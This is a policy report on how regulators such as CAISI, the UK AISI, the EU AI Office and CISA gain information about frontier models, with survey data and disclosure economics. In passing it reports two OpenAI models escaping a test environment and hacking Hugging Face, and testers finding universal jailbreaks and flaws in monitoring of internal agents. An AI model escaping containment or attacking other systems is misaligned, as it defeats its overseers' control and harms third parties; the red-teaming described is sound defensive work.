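# Regulatory capacity and the information gap over frontier AI models

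## Frontier models and the public bodies that oversee them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. That level rises quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples from March 2025, and both are now several generations old. Few companies can afford to train such a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead, followed by other American firms and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek. A company that trains a frontier model is called its developer.

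The same model can help a bank repair its software and help a thief break into it, so governments have good reason to want to know what it can do. Yet the public bodies responsible for banks, markets and computer networks usually learn about a new model after its developer does, and sometimes after its early users, the outside companies allowed to use it before general release. The information gap is the difference between what developers and early users know about a model and what the responsible public body knows. How far an agency can narrow that gap depends on its regulatory capacity, which is its ability to do its job and requires authority, information, expertise, tools, money and time.

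### From training to general release

In training, the developer's computers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well, then adjust them further so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Until training ends, there is no single finished model to inspect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that the company takes "snapshots" of the model during training. It also keeps a "helpful only" version without the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Only the developer's staff and the outsiders it invites have access to these versions.

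*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only inside the organisation that developed it, where it already does real work. This often starts before training has ended. Employees may get a version with fewer safeguards and much wider permissions than any customer would. It might read the company's private code, run programs on its servers or launch the training of another model. Anthropic worried that an early version of Mythos Preview might damage its systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely. Internal use began on February 24, 2026.

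Hardly anyone outside a company can see a model that it uses only internally. Such a model produces none of the user complaints, press coverage or independent research that a product on the market does, and Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do. Mandatory reporting is part of the answer. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point to the private periodic reports that developers must file under new rules in California, New York and the EU. How far the EU's AI Act itself covers internal use is still an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Companies can also invite outside evaluators to examine their models. Between March and June 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR examined the most capable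 internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public facts about how those companies used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). However, METR is a private body with no public powers.

Developers test their models mostly during internal use rather than after it. Anthropic ran most of the tests on Mythos Preview itself. It also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to check for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. It then used their results in its own risk assessment and made the release decision itself. The public received an account of the tests and the decision on the day of the announcement.

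In a restricted release, only organisations the developer chooses can use a model. Anthropic announced one for Mythos Preview on April 7, six weeks after its own staff had started using the model, and limited the partners to cybersecurity work. General release, which lets anyone sign up, followed nine weeks later with Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

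Restricted release is no longer always a stage before public release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Both versions are available at the same time, and there is no date on which the restricted version will become the general one. A regulator who waits for general release and then buys a subscription gets Fable, and can learn rather little from it about what Mythos will do.

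Developers hold models back because of what the models can now do. Anthropic reported that, in testing before the November release, the 5.2 models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Computer security is the clearest example of an ability that is both useful and dangerous. Mythos Preview, the spring version, could already find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic said it withheld the model from the public mainly because this ability is useful to attackers as well as defenders. It added in a footnote that its own safety policy had not required the decision, which therefore rested on the company's judgement.

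OpenAI has since paused work earlier in the development process. In August 2026, it had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its internal risk rules. It had also just dealt with a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. It stopped reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. One reason given in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is that developing and testing a model internally becomes riskier as the model grows more capable, so danger can arise well before any customer or regulator has access to it.

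Sometimes the delay comes from government. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic had to switch them off for all customers. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the US government's request. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy organisation opposed to the administration, describes both episodes in its critique *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

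### Four kinds of public body

Sector regulators oversee an industry, whatever technology it uses. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) writes and enforces the rules for American securities markets. It can inspect a broker, demand its records and take it to court. Bank supervisors such as the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England examine banks and can order them to fix weak controls. A bank that relies on a frontier model therefore answers to its supervisor for the consequences, but the company that trained the model does not, except in limited cases, such as when it is a supplier to banks.

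These regulators took Mythos seriously from the start. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) quotes a May 1 speech in which Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, promised to keep considering supervisory approaches "as we learn more about this tool". By then, some of the companies the Fed supervises, including JPMorgan Chase, one of Anthropic's launch partners, had been able to use Mythos for more than three weeks.

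The main civilian cyber-defence agency in the United States is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which can issue "binding operational directives" to civilian federal agencies but not to private companies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of June 2, 2026, also requires CISA to help state authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The EU's cyber-defence agency, ENISA, advises and supports the member states, while national authorities handle enforcement.

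The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, is an unusual but important member of this group. Under the June order, its director decides which models are capable enough in cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August, in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, that the agency was taking a key role in the resulting test programme.

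Testing institutes evaluate models but are not regulators. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and works through agreements with developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If CAISI finds a problem, the developer decides whether to fix it; NIST calls such fixes "voluntary product improvements". Like CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science and technology department, depends on developers' cooperation and cannot block a release.

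The newest group regulates AI itself. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and has legal powers over their developers. In the United States, the states have moved first. New York is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office will have the power to make rules under a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Lawyers at Davis Polk note that the office will administer the law and enforce parts of it, while the state attorney general will enforce others. The office will receive reports of serious safety incidents from developers and members of the public, as well as developers' assessments of their own risks, as Morrison Foerster describes in *New York Amends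 the RAISE Act*. Kwon and Casper point out that the risk assessments are summaries that omit the underlying test data, and that neither New York's law nor California's similar one gives the state an independent way to verify them.

Public bodies often have either the ability to test models or the power to regulate, but not both. CAISI might discover that a model can break into a brokerage's systems and have no power to make anyone act on it. The SEC could order changes at the brokerage, but it would have to learn about the problem from someone else.

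This split between testing and enforcement is avoidable. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where the regulator keeps inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial plans and results before a drug reaches the market. The split is also incomplete. The AI Act gives the EU AI Office the power both to evaluate models and to penalise developers. In June, CAISI's parent department took a model away from every customer, but it used an export law to do so, and the executive order issued ten days earlier had expressly declined to authorise any licensing requirement. Keeping the two jobs apart also has some merit, since a developer may be more willing to hand an unprotected model to a tester who cannot fine it.

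Regulators would therefore benefit from a good channel to the people who test the models. CAISI has the beginnings of one. Evaluators from across the US government may join its tests, and a task force of experts from several agencies gives regular feedback. But the task force concentrates on national security, so the questions of bank examiners and market regulators are peripheral to its work. The June order also partly separates authority from expertise. It makes the Treasury the lead on a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, while the offices that hold much of the government's cyber expertise only consult. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* questions this arrangement.

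### Briefings, licences to use and evaluation access

There are at least three kinds of "access" to a model, and what an agency can learn depends on which kind it has. Officials and companies often talk about them as if they were one.

In a briefing, somebody tells officials about a model. In June, OpenAI previewed its plans and GPT-5.6's capabilities to the US government before the launch. Another example is the spring meeting where the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chairman gathered the largest banks to discuss Mythos, a meeting that Bowman called extremely beneficial. Briefings can be prompt and candid, but officials learn only what the speakers know and choose to share, and they cannot check it.

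A licence lets an agency use a model under the developer's terms, usually with the safeguards on. The help that CISA must give hospitals and small banks is of this kind. An agency could scan its own software for flaws and would become familiar with the model in the process. But the terms may prohibit many other uses. Anthropic's first Mythos partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, so a financial regulator on the same terms could not have tested how well it plans a market fraud.

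Evaluation access is permission to test a model and the technical means to do so. NIST reports that developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and that their agreements with CAISI allow testing in classified settings.

Suppose a bank supervisor wants to know whether a new model could break into a payment system. In a briefing, the supervisor gets the developer's own answer. With a licence to use the public version, the supervisor can ask the model to try, and it will probably refuse. The refusal is evidence that the safeguard works against that wording, but almost no evidence about whether the model could break in. A criminal might still use that ability through cleverer wording or a stolen copy of the restricted version. With evaluation access, the supervisor's testers can build a replica of the payment system and test whether the model can break into it with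 its safeguards removed. They would need the skill to build the replica, and the result would hold only for the version they tested.

Much depends on what "access" means in the June order. The order provides for federal government "access" to covered models and for a classified process to measure their cyber abilities, so presumably at least the NSA can run tests. It is unclear whether the Treasury or any financial regulator would get more than a summary. The administration finalised the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November it declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

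## What regulatory capacity consists of

A regulator's capacity depends on the task. The EU AI Office may find it easy to check whether a developer has filed its documents and very hard to find out whether the developer's newest model could break into a payment system. Both tasks require authority, information, expertise, tools, money and time, in very different amounts.

### The six parts

Authority is the legal power to make somebody act, for example to hand over documents, open a model to testers or pay a fine. In spring 2026 the AI Office did not have enough of it. Its talks with Anthropic about Mythos had not produced access, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*,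 an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Until then, Anthropic could decline the AI Office's requests.

Information means facts about a particular model and what people are doing with it. In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, 高 reports.

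Expertise is the ability to interpret information. An official who receives a developer's test results has to judge whether the tests were hard enough and whether the model performed as well as it could. The AI Office was created in June 2024, but its safety unit had no appointed head until December 2025, when the Office still lacked a lead scientific adviser, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*.

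Tools include computing power, test software, secure rooms and usable databases. World Bank staff, writing in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), describe a lack of these tools among financial authorities in poorer countries. Many of these authorities are trying to fit AI into outdated computer systems, and their data are often fragmented or in formats that software cannot readily use. They may therefore have no practical way to search the bank records they are legally entitled to see.

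Funding pays for expertise and tools, but an agency can lose funding while its legal powers stay the same. Axios reported in *Scoop* that CISA has lost more than a third of its workforce and millions of dollars in funding. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like".

Time covers both how long an agency has before it must act and how long it needs to prepare. EU member states had until August 2, 2025 to name a single contact point for AI market surveillance. By March 2026, only eight had notified the Commission of their choice, according to the parliamentary briefing that 高 cites. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026.

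One objection to this list is that it leaves out how an agency is organised. Two agencies with the same budget, staff and powers can perform very differently if one has unclear lines of responsibility. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, calls readiness for AI a "composite capacity problem" and places much of the emphasis on organisation. Xavier's framework also has six parts, but they are activities, such as monitoring what models can do and revising the rules on a fixed cycle. The article synthesises existing research and does not test the framework on any agency.

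The objection is fair. One Commission team enforces its rules for online platforms, and another, the AI Office, enforces the AI Act. ChatGPT now falls under both. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the policy researcher Lena-Maria Böswald sees the main remaining gap as institutional and wants the two teams to connect their risk assessments. More money would not by itself make them do so. An agency needs the six parts to act, but they do not guarantee that it will act well.

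### Legal authority, independence and political will

A new law does not by itself create the capacity to carry it out, though people often treat the two as the same. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) show the difference in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, a US study that predates the current generation of models. They checked whether the federal government had carried out two executive orders and one act of Congress on AI, and could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 legal requirements. Nearly half of the agencies they examined had failed to publish an inventory of their AI uses, including some that plainly used AI. The study relied on public evidence, so agencies may have done some of the work without disclosing it. But the requirements were binding and had deadlines, and the agencies clearly had the legal authority to meet them.

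Independence, meaning freedom from interference by ministers or industry, does not guarantee capacity, and an agency can have capacity without it. The UK AI Security Institute has one of the largest technical teams of its kind, but it is part of a government department, so ministers can redirect it. The AI Office belongs to the European Commission, which also wants Europe's AI industry to grow. Better staffing would increase the AI Office's capacity without changing its independence.

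Political will is harder to tell apart from capacity, because a lack of either looks like inaction from outside. Brussels seems short of both. According to Uuk's summary of a September 2026 New York Times investigation, which drew on more than 20 interviews, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. The investigation also found that staffing and budget constraints, which are limits on capacity, had hampered enforcement of the AI Act.

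A rough way to distinguish a lack of will from a lack of capacity is to imagine that the responsible minister orders the agency to act tomorrow. If the agency could carry out the order, it had lacked will, but if it would first have to recruit staff, it lacks capacity. The test works only in the short run, since politicians who do not want enforcement can decline to pay for it. During the 2026 revision of the AI Act, members of the European Parliament proposed that the AI Office should have adequate human, financial and technical resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The amount would therefore still depend on the ordinary budget negotiations.

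### Four public bodies compared

CAISI, UK AISI, the AI Office and CISA do different jobs, so a larger staff does not necessarily mean a more capable body. The table gives the most recent figures for each, with a dash where there is no reliable figure.

| Body | Powers over developers | Staff | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | None; tests models by agreement | — | — |
| UK AISI | None; tests models by agreement | About 250, some 90 of them technical (August 2025) | £100 million, according to Transformer |
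| EU AI Office | Can demand information and access to models, order changes and impose fines | More than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit (2026) | €46.5 million, according to Transformer |
| CISA (US) | None; its binding directives cover civilian federal agencies | Down by more than a third, according to Axios | Proposed cut of up to $707 million, according to Axios |

The British staff numbers come from AISI itself, as reported in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. They are more than a year old.

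Computing power is difficult to compare because the amount an evaluator needs depends on the test. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and the evaluator only sends questions, a modest budget is enough. An evaluator who wants to retrain the model, or to study its internal workings without the developer watching, needs a copy of it and many expensive chips.

Just before the EU AI Office's enforcement powers began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the Office's evaluation unit at 36. The Commission's figure is slightly higher. According to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in the AI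 safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The New York Times also counted about 40 in September.

The difference between 36 and 40 could come from vacancies or from a different way of counting. Virkkunen's figure deserves more weight because it is an official answer to a parliamentary question on this point. The figure of 36 covers only part of the Office. The European Commission's website lists six units, one of which handles regulation and compliance, and gives a total of "more than 125", presumably an older count.

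On July 31, the Commission announced that 38 more people would join the AI Office to monitor AI companies, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). This third, very similar number makes confusion even more likely. If the safety unit still had about 40 people in late September, most of the new staff either had not arrived or had gone to other units. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes a plan for 53 more posts, partly to centralise enforcement.

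The Office has grown. In early 2025 the German MEP Axel Voss counted around 85 staff, about 30 of them working on the AI Act, and called for more than 200. Euronews (2025) reported that the Office had 100 staff by May 2025 and that the Commission was aiming for 140 by the end of the year.

The safety unit's 40 people may not be enough. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and threats to fundamental rights. An even split would put eight people on each area, and they would have to cover American, Chinese and European developers. A year earlier, AISI had more than twice as many technical staff, though it had no law to enforce.

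CISA's figures come from the press and are weaker evidence of lost capacity than they may seem. The $707 million is the most that President Trump proposed to cut for the coming fiscal year, and Congress decides the agency's funding. Some of the lost capacity may also have moved elsewhere, since the administration has given the White House's national cyber director more influence over policy and shifted some programmes to state and local governments.

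In the same article, Axios reported that CISA lacked access to Mythos Preview while the NSA was using it, though Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's capabilities. The cuts may not be the reason, since Axios said it was unclear whether the turmoil at CISA had played any role. The NSA's access shows only that the government as a whole was not shut out.

### Whether the weakest part limits the whole

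If an agency needs all six parts, the weakest one presumably limits its overall capacity. Alternatively, strength in one part could partly make up for weakness in another.

If each of the six parts is scored from 0 to 1, an agency's capacity on the strict view equals its lowest score. On the looser view, it could be the geometric mean, the sixth root of all six scores multiplied together. An agency with five scores of 0.9 and one of 0.3 then has a capacity of 0.3 on the strict view and about 0.75 on the looser one. On both views, a zero for any part makes capacity zero, and improving the weakest part helps most. With the geometric mean, raising the 0.3 to 0.4 brings capacity to 0.79, while raising one of the 0.9s to 1 brings it only to 0.76. These scores are invented, and nobody has measured real agencies this way, but they show how much an agency's capacity depends on whether strong parts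 can make up for weak ones.

Contrary to the strict view, a regulator with little authority can still get access to a new model if the company agrees. In the spring of 2026, the AI Office had technical staff but little authority. It failed to get Mythos from Anthropic, but OpenAI gave the Commission access to one of its new models in the same period, as IAPP reported, months before anyone could compel it to.

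On a larger scale, the testing institutes CAISI and AISI have used expertise and tools to make up for missing authority. Developers find their skilled testers and secure facilities useful, and so share information with them that other agencies would need a legal power to obtain. But neither institute can order a developer to fix a problem, and a developer that dislikes the findings can share less next time.

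Agencies can also draw on each other's capacity. Pisonero Hernández notes that ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, and that Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos. If agencies share what they learn, the weakest part of any one agency matters less than the weakest part of the group.

The AI Office has had much more authority since August 2. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That is quick for a new enforcement body, but its authority still has a gap. According to the New York Times investigation, the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so the Hugging Face break-in fell into a legal grey area. More staff could not have settled that question, and here the strict view looks right.

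More funding can make up for much of the capacity an agency lacks, but slowly. According to the World Bank, among financial authorities in poorer countries, those with the most advanced uses of AI had generally been experimenting for six to eight years, since well before chatbots became popular. Doubling an agency's budget today would not immediately give it that much experience, but the agency could hire people who already have it, if they are willing to come.

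The strict rule therefore holds when a part is almost entirely missing and nobody outside the agency can supply it. In other cases it understates what an agency can achieve, but it is still a good guide to where to spend additional money.

### The Cambridge survey

The broadest evidence on financial regulators' capacity comes from an April 2026 report by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge. It covers 628 organisations: 130 central banks and other authorities, 149 traditional financial institutions, 203 fintechs (financial technology firms) and 146 companies that sell AI to the industry. They answered online questionnaires between October 2025 and January 2026, so their answers predate Mythos.

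Each organisation rated its own adoption of AI on a five-step scale: very limited or none, exploring, piloting, scaling and transforming. Among the financial firms, 40% chose one of the top two steps, compared with 20% of the authorities. Only two authorities, or 2%, chose "transforming", compared with 14% of firms. In rich countries, 33% of authorities chose one of the top two steps, compared with 10% elsewhere.

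In this survey, an authority's "adoption" means its own use of AI. Adoption is some evidence that the authority has tools and is familiar with the technology, but weak evidence that it can supervise. An authority might use a language model to sort consumer complaints without knowing how to test the model a bank relies on, while another might use no AI and still supervise the bank's controls well.

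The report itself gets this point wrong. It finds that 52% of firms but only 28% of authorities are at least piloting AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps on their own. It calls this difference a "regulatory blind spot" and suggests that the industry may be outpacing the adoption of tools for overseeing agents. But the question was about using agents, so the low figure for authorities does not show that they cannot oversee them.

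Respondents rated their own adoption without an external check, so "scaling" may mean different things at a large central bank and a small insurance supervisor. Participation was voluntary, and organisations interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. If that is also true of the authorities, adoption among them is lower than the survey suggests.

The answers about data collection are more informative, because an authority either collects data or doesn't. Of 120 authorities, 24% collect data on the industry's adoption of AI, 34% plan to start within two years, and 43% have no such plan (percentages are rounded). Fewer collect data on more specific matters, including firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers (18%), cyber risks related to AI (13%), and market movements caused by many firms' AI systems acting alike (5%).

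Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in about seven months, so an authority that waits two years to start collecting statistics, until 2028, will be counting the use of models that do not exist yet. Still, an authority that collects no statistics may know more than its survey answer suggests, because its examiners can learn about a bank's AI during an ordinary inspection, which the survey would not capture.

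Among the authorities, 48% named a lack of training as an obstacle to their own use of AI, 47% a lack of talent, and 45% technology and infrastructure. When asked about priorities for overseeing AI, 79% chose clearer guidance and 79% chose investment in supervisory tools, skills and test environments. Only 44% of the financial firms prioritised that investment, perhaps because the authorities would be testing them.

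The survey offers little evidence about the United States. Only two of the 130 authorities operate in North America. The published list of participants includes a Canadian self-regulatory body and the Ontario Securities Commission, but not the SEC or the Federal Reserve.

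## What developers and early users know that regulators do not

An authority that collects data on frontier models has to decide what to ask. It may not know whether a model exists, what it can do, how people use it, or whether its safeguards work. It can know a lot about one of these and little about the others. In April 2026, anyone who read the news knew that Mythos Preview existed and roughly what it could do, but few people outside Anthropic and its partners knew how those partners were using it.

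### Four questions about a model

Regulators can easily find out that a model exists once it is on sale. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, recalls that governments used to learn of a new cutting-edge model only when its developer announced it or chose to tell them in advance. A model kept inside the company is harder to notice, and it may soon change. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then trains further and connects to more tools through daily adjustments in February. By March it may be much more capable, though the company judged each change too small to report. The company can also turn one assessed system into several variants for different purposes. A regulator could therefore know that a model exists without knowing which versions are running.

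The developer knows more than anyone else about what a model can do, but Belfield points out that people often discover a model's abilities only after training, or even after release. Charnock and colleagues note that giving a model more computing power while it works on a problem can raise its effective abilities far above what its training would suggest. A developer that runs an internal model with a lot of computing power may therefore see abilities that a government tester with little computing power never does.

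Information about use includes which tasks people give the model, how long it works without human direction, and which systems it can reach. Developers publish some of this in general terms. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. An outsider can infer that the model does a lot of work at Anthropic, but not what that work is or who checks it.

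Developers may be wrong about their own safeguards, and outside testers have found flaws that developers did not know about. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. They also report that British and American government testers examined non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety filters and found "universal jailbreaks", methods that get past a model's safeguards on almost any request. The companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

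On each question, a regulator may lack the facts because nobody has supplied them, or may have them but be unable to evaluate them.

| Question | A fact the regulator has not received | A fact it has but may be unable to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model exist? | An unannounced model in internal use | A list of versions that does not show which changes matter |
| What can it do? | Test results that the developer kept private | A published score from testers who may not have tried very hard |
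| How do people use it? | Records of what the model did for staff and customers | A summary that lists "coding" and "research assistance" |
| Do the safeguards work? | Weaknesses that the developer found and did not publish | A description of a filter that nobody at the agency knows how to attack |

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on the risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research. METR (2026) reviewed that section, later updated its review, and said it expected Anthropic to change the public report in line with the update. An agency without staff who could do similar work would not have been able to tell that the original report needed changes. Disclosure rules can supply missing facts, but an agency that cannot assess the facts it already has needs expertise, and more documents could make its job harder.

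### Developers, early users and supervisors

Under restricted release, a bank that runs a frontier model on its own software learns which flaws the model found, how many of them were real, and how long the repairs took. The developer may see some of this in its logs, depending on the contract, but it does not know the bank's systems well enough to judge how much a given flaw matters. The bank's supervisor knows neither what the bank has found nor what the developer has seen unless someone tells it.

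The bank, in turn, knows much less than the developer about how the model was trained, what it did in tests without safeguards, and what newer versions the developer is using internally. So a supervisor faces one information gap with the bank and another with the developer. It has far more power to narrow the first, since its examiners can ask the bank for the list of flaws and how staff use the model. This may be the easiest information about a frontier model for a financial supervisor to get.

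A bank's account of a model is incomplete because even a candid bank can describe only the uses that its contract with the developer allows. The bank also has reasons to withhold information, since a list of unfixed security flaws in its payment system is embarrassing, and dangerous if it leaks.

The supervisor has one advantage over both companies, which is that it can compare problems across many firms. If a dozen banks each find the same flaw in one supplier's software, each bank may think the problem is its own, but a supervisor that asks all of them can see the pattern. This depends on the supervisor asking, and few of the authorities in the Cambridge survey collected data on firms' AI suppliers.

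### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists worked out much of the theory of this problem in the 1980s while studying monopolies. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) models a firm that knows its own costs and a regulator that does not. The regulator sets a price and a subsidy based on the cost the firm reports, so the firm has a reason to exaggerate. Baron and Myerson look for the prices and subsidies that maximise expected social welfare while ensuring that the firm never makes a loss and never gains by lying.

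In the simplest version, the best price for a firm that reports a cost of *c* per unit is

*p*(*c*) = *c* + (1 − *α*) *F*(*c*) / *f*(*c*)

Here *F*(*c*) is the probability that the cost is *c* or less, *f*(*c*) is the probability density at *c*, and *α* is the weight the regulator gives a dollar of the firm's profit compared with a dollar for consumers. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 30 and *α* is one half. A firm with a cost of 10 then charges 10, one with a cost of 20 charges 25, and one with a cost of 30 charges 40.

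To get a low-cost firm to report its costs truthfully, the regulator has to leave it some profit, which economists call an information rent. The more a high-cost firm would sell, the more a low-cost firm could gain by posing as one, and the larger this rent has to be. Setting a high price for the high-cost firm reduces the rent by cutting that firm's sales. Consumers therefore pay for the regulator's ignorance through both the rent and prices above cost.

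Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, add hidden action to hidden information. The regulator can see what the firm spent but not whether a high figure reflects a difficult job or a lack of effort. Tirole (2018) describes these two problems in lecture slides as the firm's superior knowledge of its "environment" and of its "actions". The solution is to offer the firm a choice of contracts and learn something from which one it picks. A firm that knows it is efficient will pick a fixed price and keep whatever it saves, while a firm with a difficult job will prefer a contract that reimburses more of its costs.

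In frontier AI, the hidden information is how dangerous a model is, and the hidden action is how much care the developer takes, for example how hard its testers try to draw out dangerous abilities. Outsiders mostly see incidents. A year without one could mean that the model is safe, the developer is careful, or everyone was lucky. *The Optimal Regulation of a Risky Monopoly* (Hiriart and Thomas, 2015) applies the theory to a firm that can cause large losses to third parties. It studies the potential conflict between keeping costs down and investing in prevention, which a developer racing to release its next model would also face.

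The comparison is limited because AI regulators do not set developers' prices or pay them subsidies. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) reworks Baron and Myerson's problem without payments to the firm. Under certain conditions, the best policy becomes a price cap, a single limit that applies whatever the firm says about its costs. By analogy, an AI regulator with nothing to offer in return for candour might do best with uniform requirements, such as a minimum level of security for every frontier model. These would be too strict for some models and too lax for others.

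Audits can improve on this. *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) models a regulator that audits a firm when it reports high costs and orders a refund if the true costs turn out to be lower than the report implied. The regulator checks high reports because a dishonest firm would overstate its costs. A dishonest AI developer would instead report that its model is safe, so testers should spend a good share of their time checking reassuring reports. An agency that chose what to test purely by the risk developers declare would give those reports the least attention.

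### When silence is informative

A regulator might not need to force developers to disclose anything if it can draw the right conclusion from their silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose closed boxes each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or be vague but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the label promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. Without a label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Sellers therefore do best by revealing the true number.

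The same reasoning applies to dangerous models. Suppose three developers know that the expected harm from their models is 10, 50 and 90 units. The regulator knows these three figures but not which developer each belongs to. If all three stay silent, the regulator can only assume the average, 50, for each. The safest developer can do better by proving that its figure is 10. The average for the two silent developers is then 70, so the middle developer gains by proving that its figure is 50. Only the most dangerous developer is still silent, and the regulator can infer that its figure is 90.

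If nobody can check the claims, all three developers say 10. The regulator learns nothing and still has to treat each of them as a 50, so the safest developer gets no credit for being safe. A rule designed for that average is too strict for the safest developer and too lax for the most dangerous one.

The developers may not know the answer either. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and withholds bad ones, and the buyer cannot tell whether a silent seller is hiding a bad result or has no result. In the example of the three developers, suppose that each has an even chance of having learned its own figure and that the regulator cannot tell which ones have. Developers that know their figure is 10 or 50 still disclose it. The silent ones are those that know their figure is 90 and those that do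 not know their figure, and their average is 60. The regulator now treats the most dangerous developer as a 60 instead of a 90, and treats a developer that does not know its figure as slightly worse than average.

Developers can even have a reason not to test their models. Suppose they must publish every test result and the regulator assigns untested models a score of 50. If a developer thinks its model is equally likely to score 10, 50 or 90, the expected score is also 50, so on average it gains nothing from an expensive test. Charnock and colleagues similarly worry that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely. A regulator could counter this by requiring developers to run the tests, or by treating untested models as dangerous.

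Whether frontier developers will be pushed to disclose in this way depends on several conditions, most of which look doubtful. The most important is that developers of safe models can prove their models are safe. A seller can prove that a box holds 100 apples, but it is much easier to prove that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. One successful break-in proves that a model can break into a payment system, but even after a hundred failures, a better prompt or more computing power might work. The developer with the safest model can therefore only partly prove that it is safe. Skilled outside testers can help, because their failure to make a model do harm is decent evidence of safety, though never proof.

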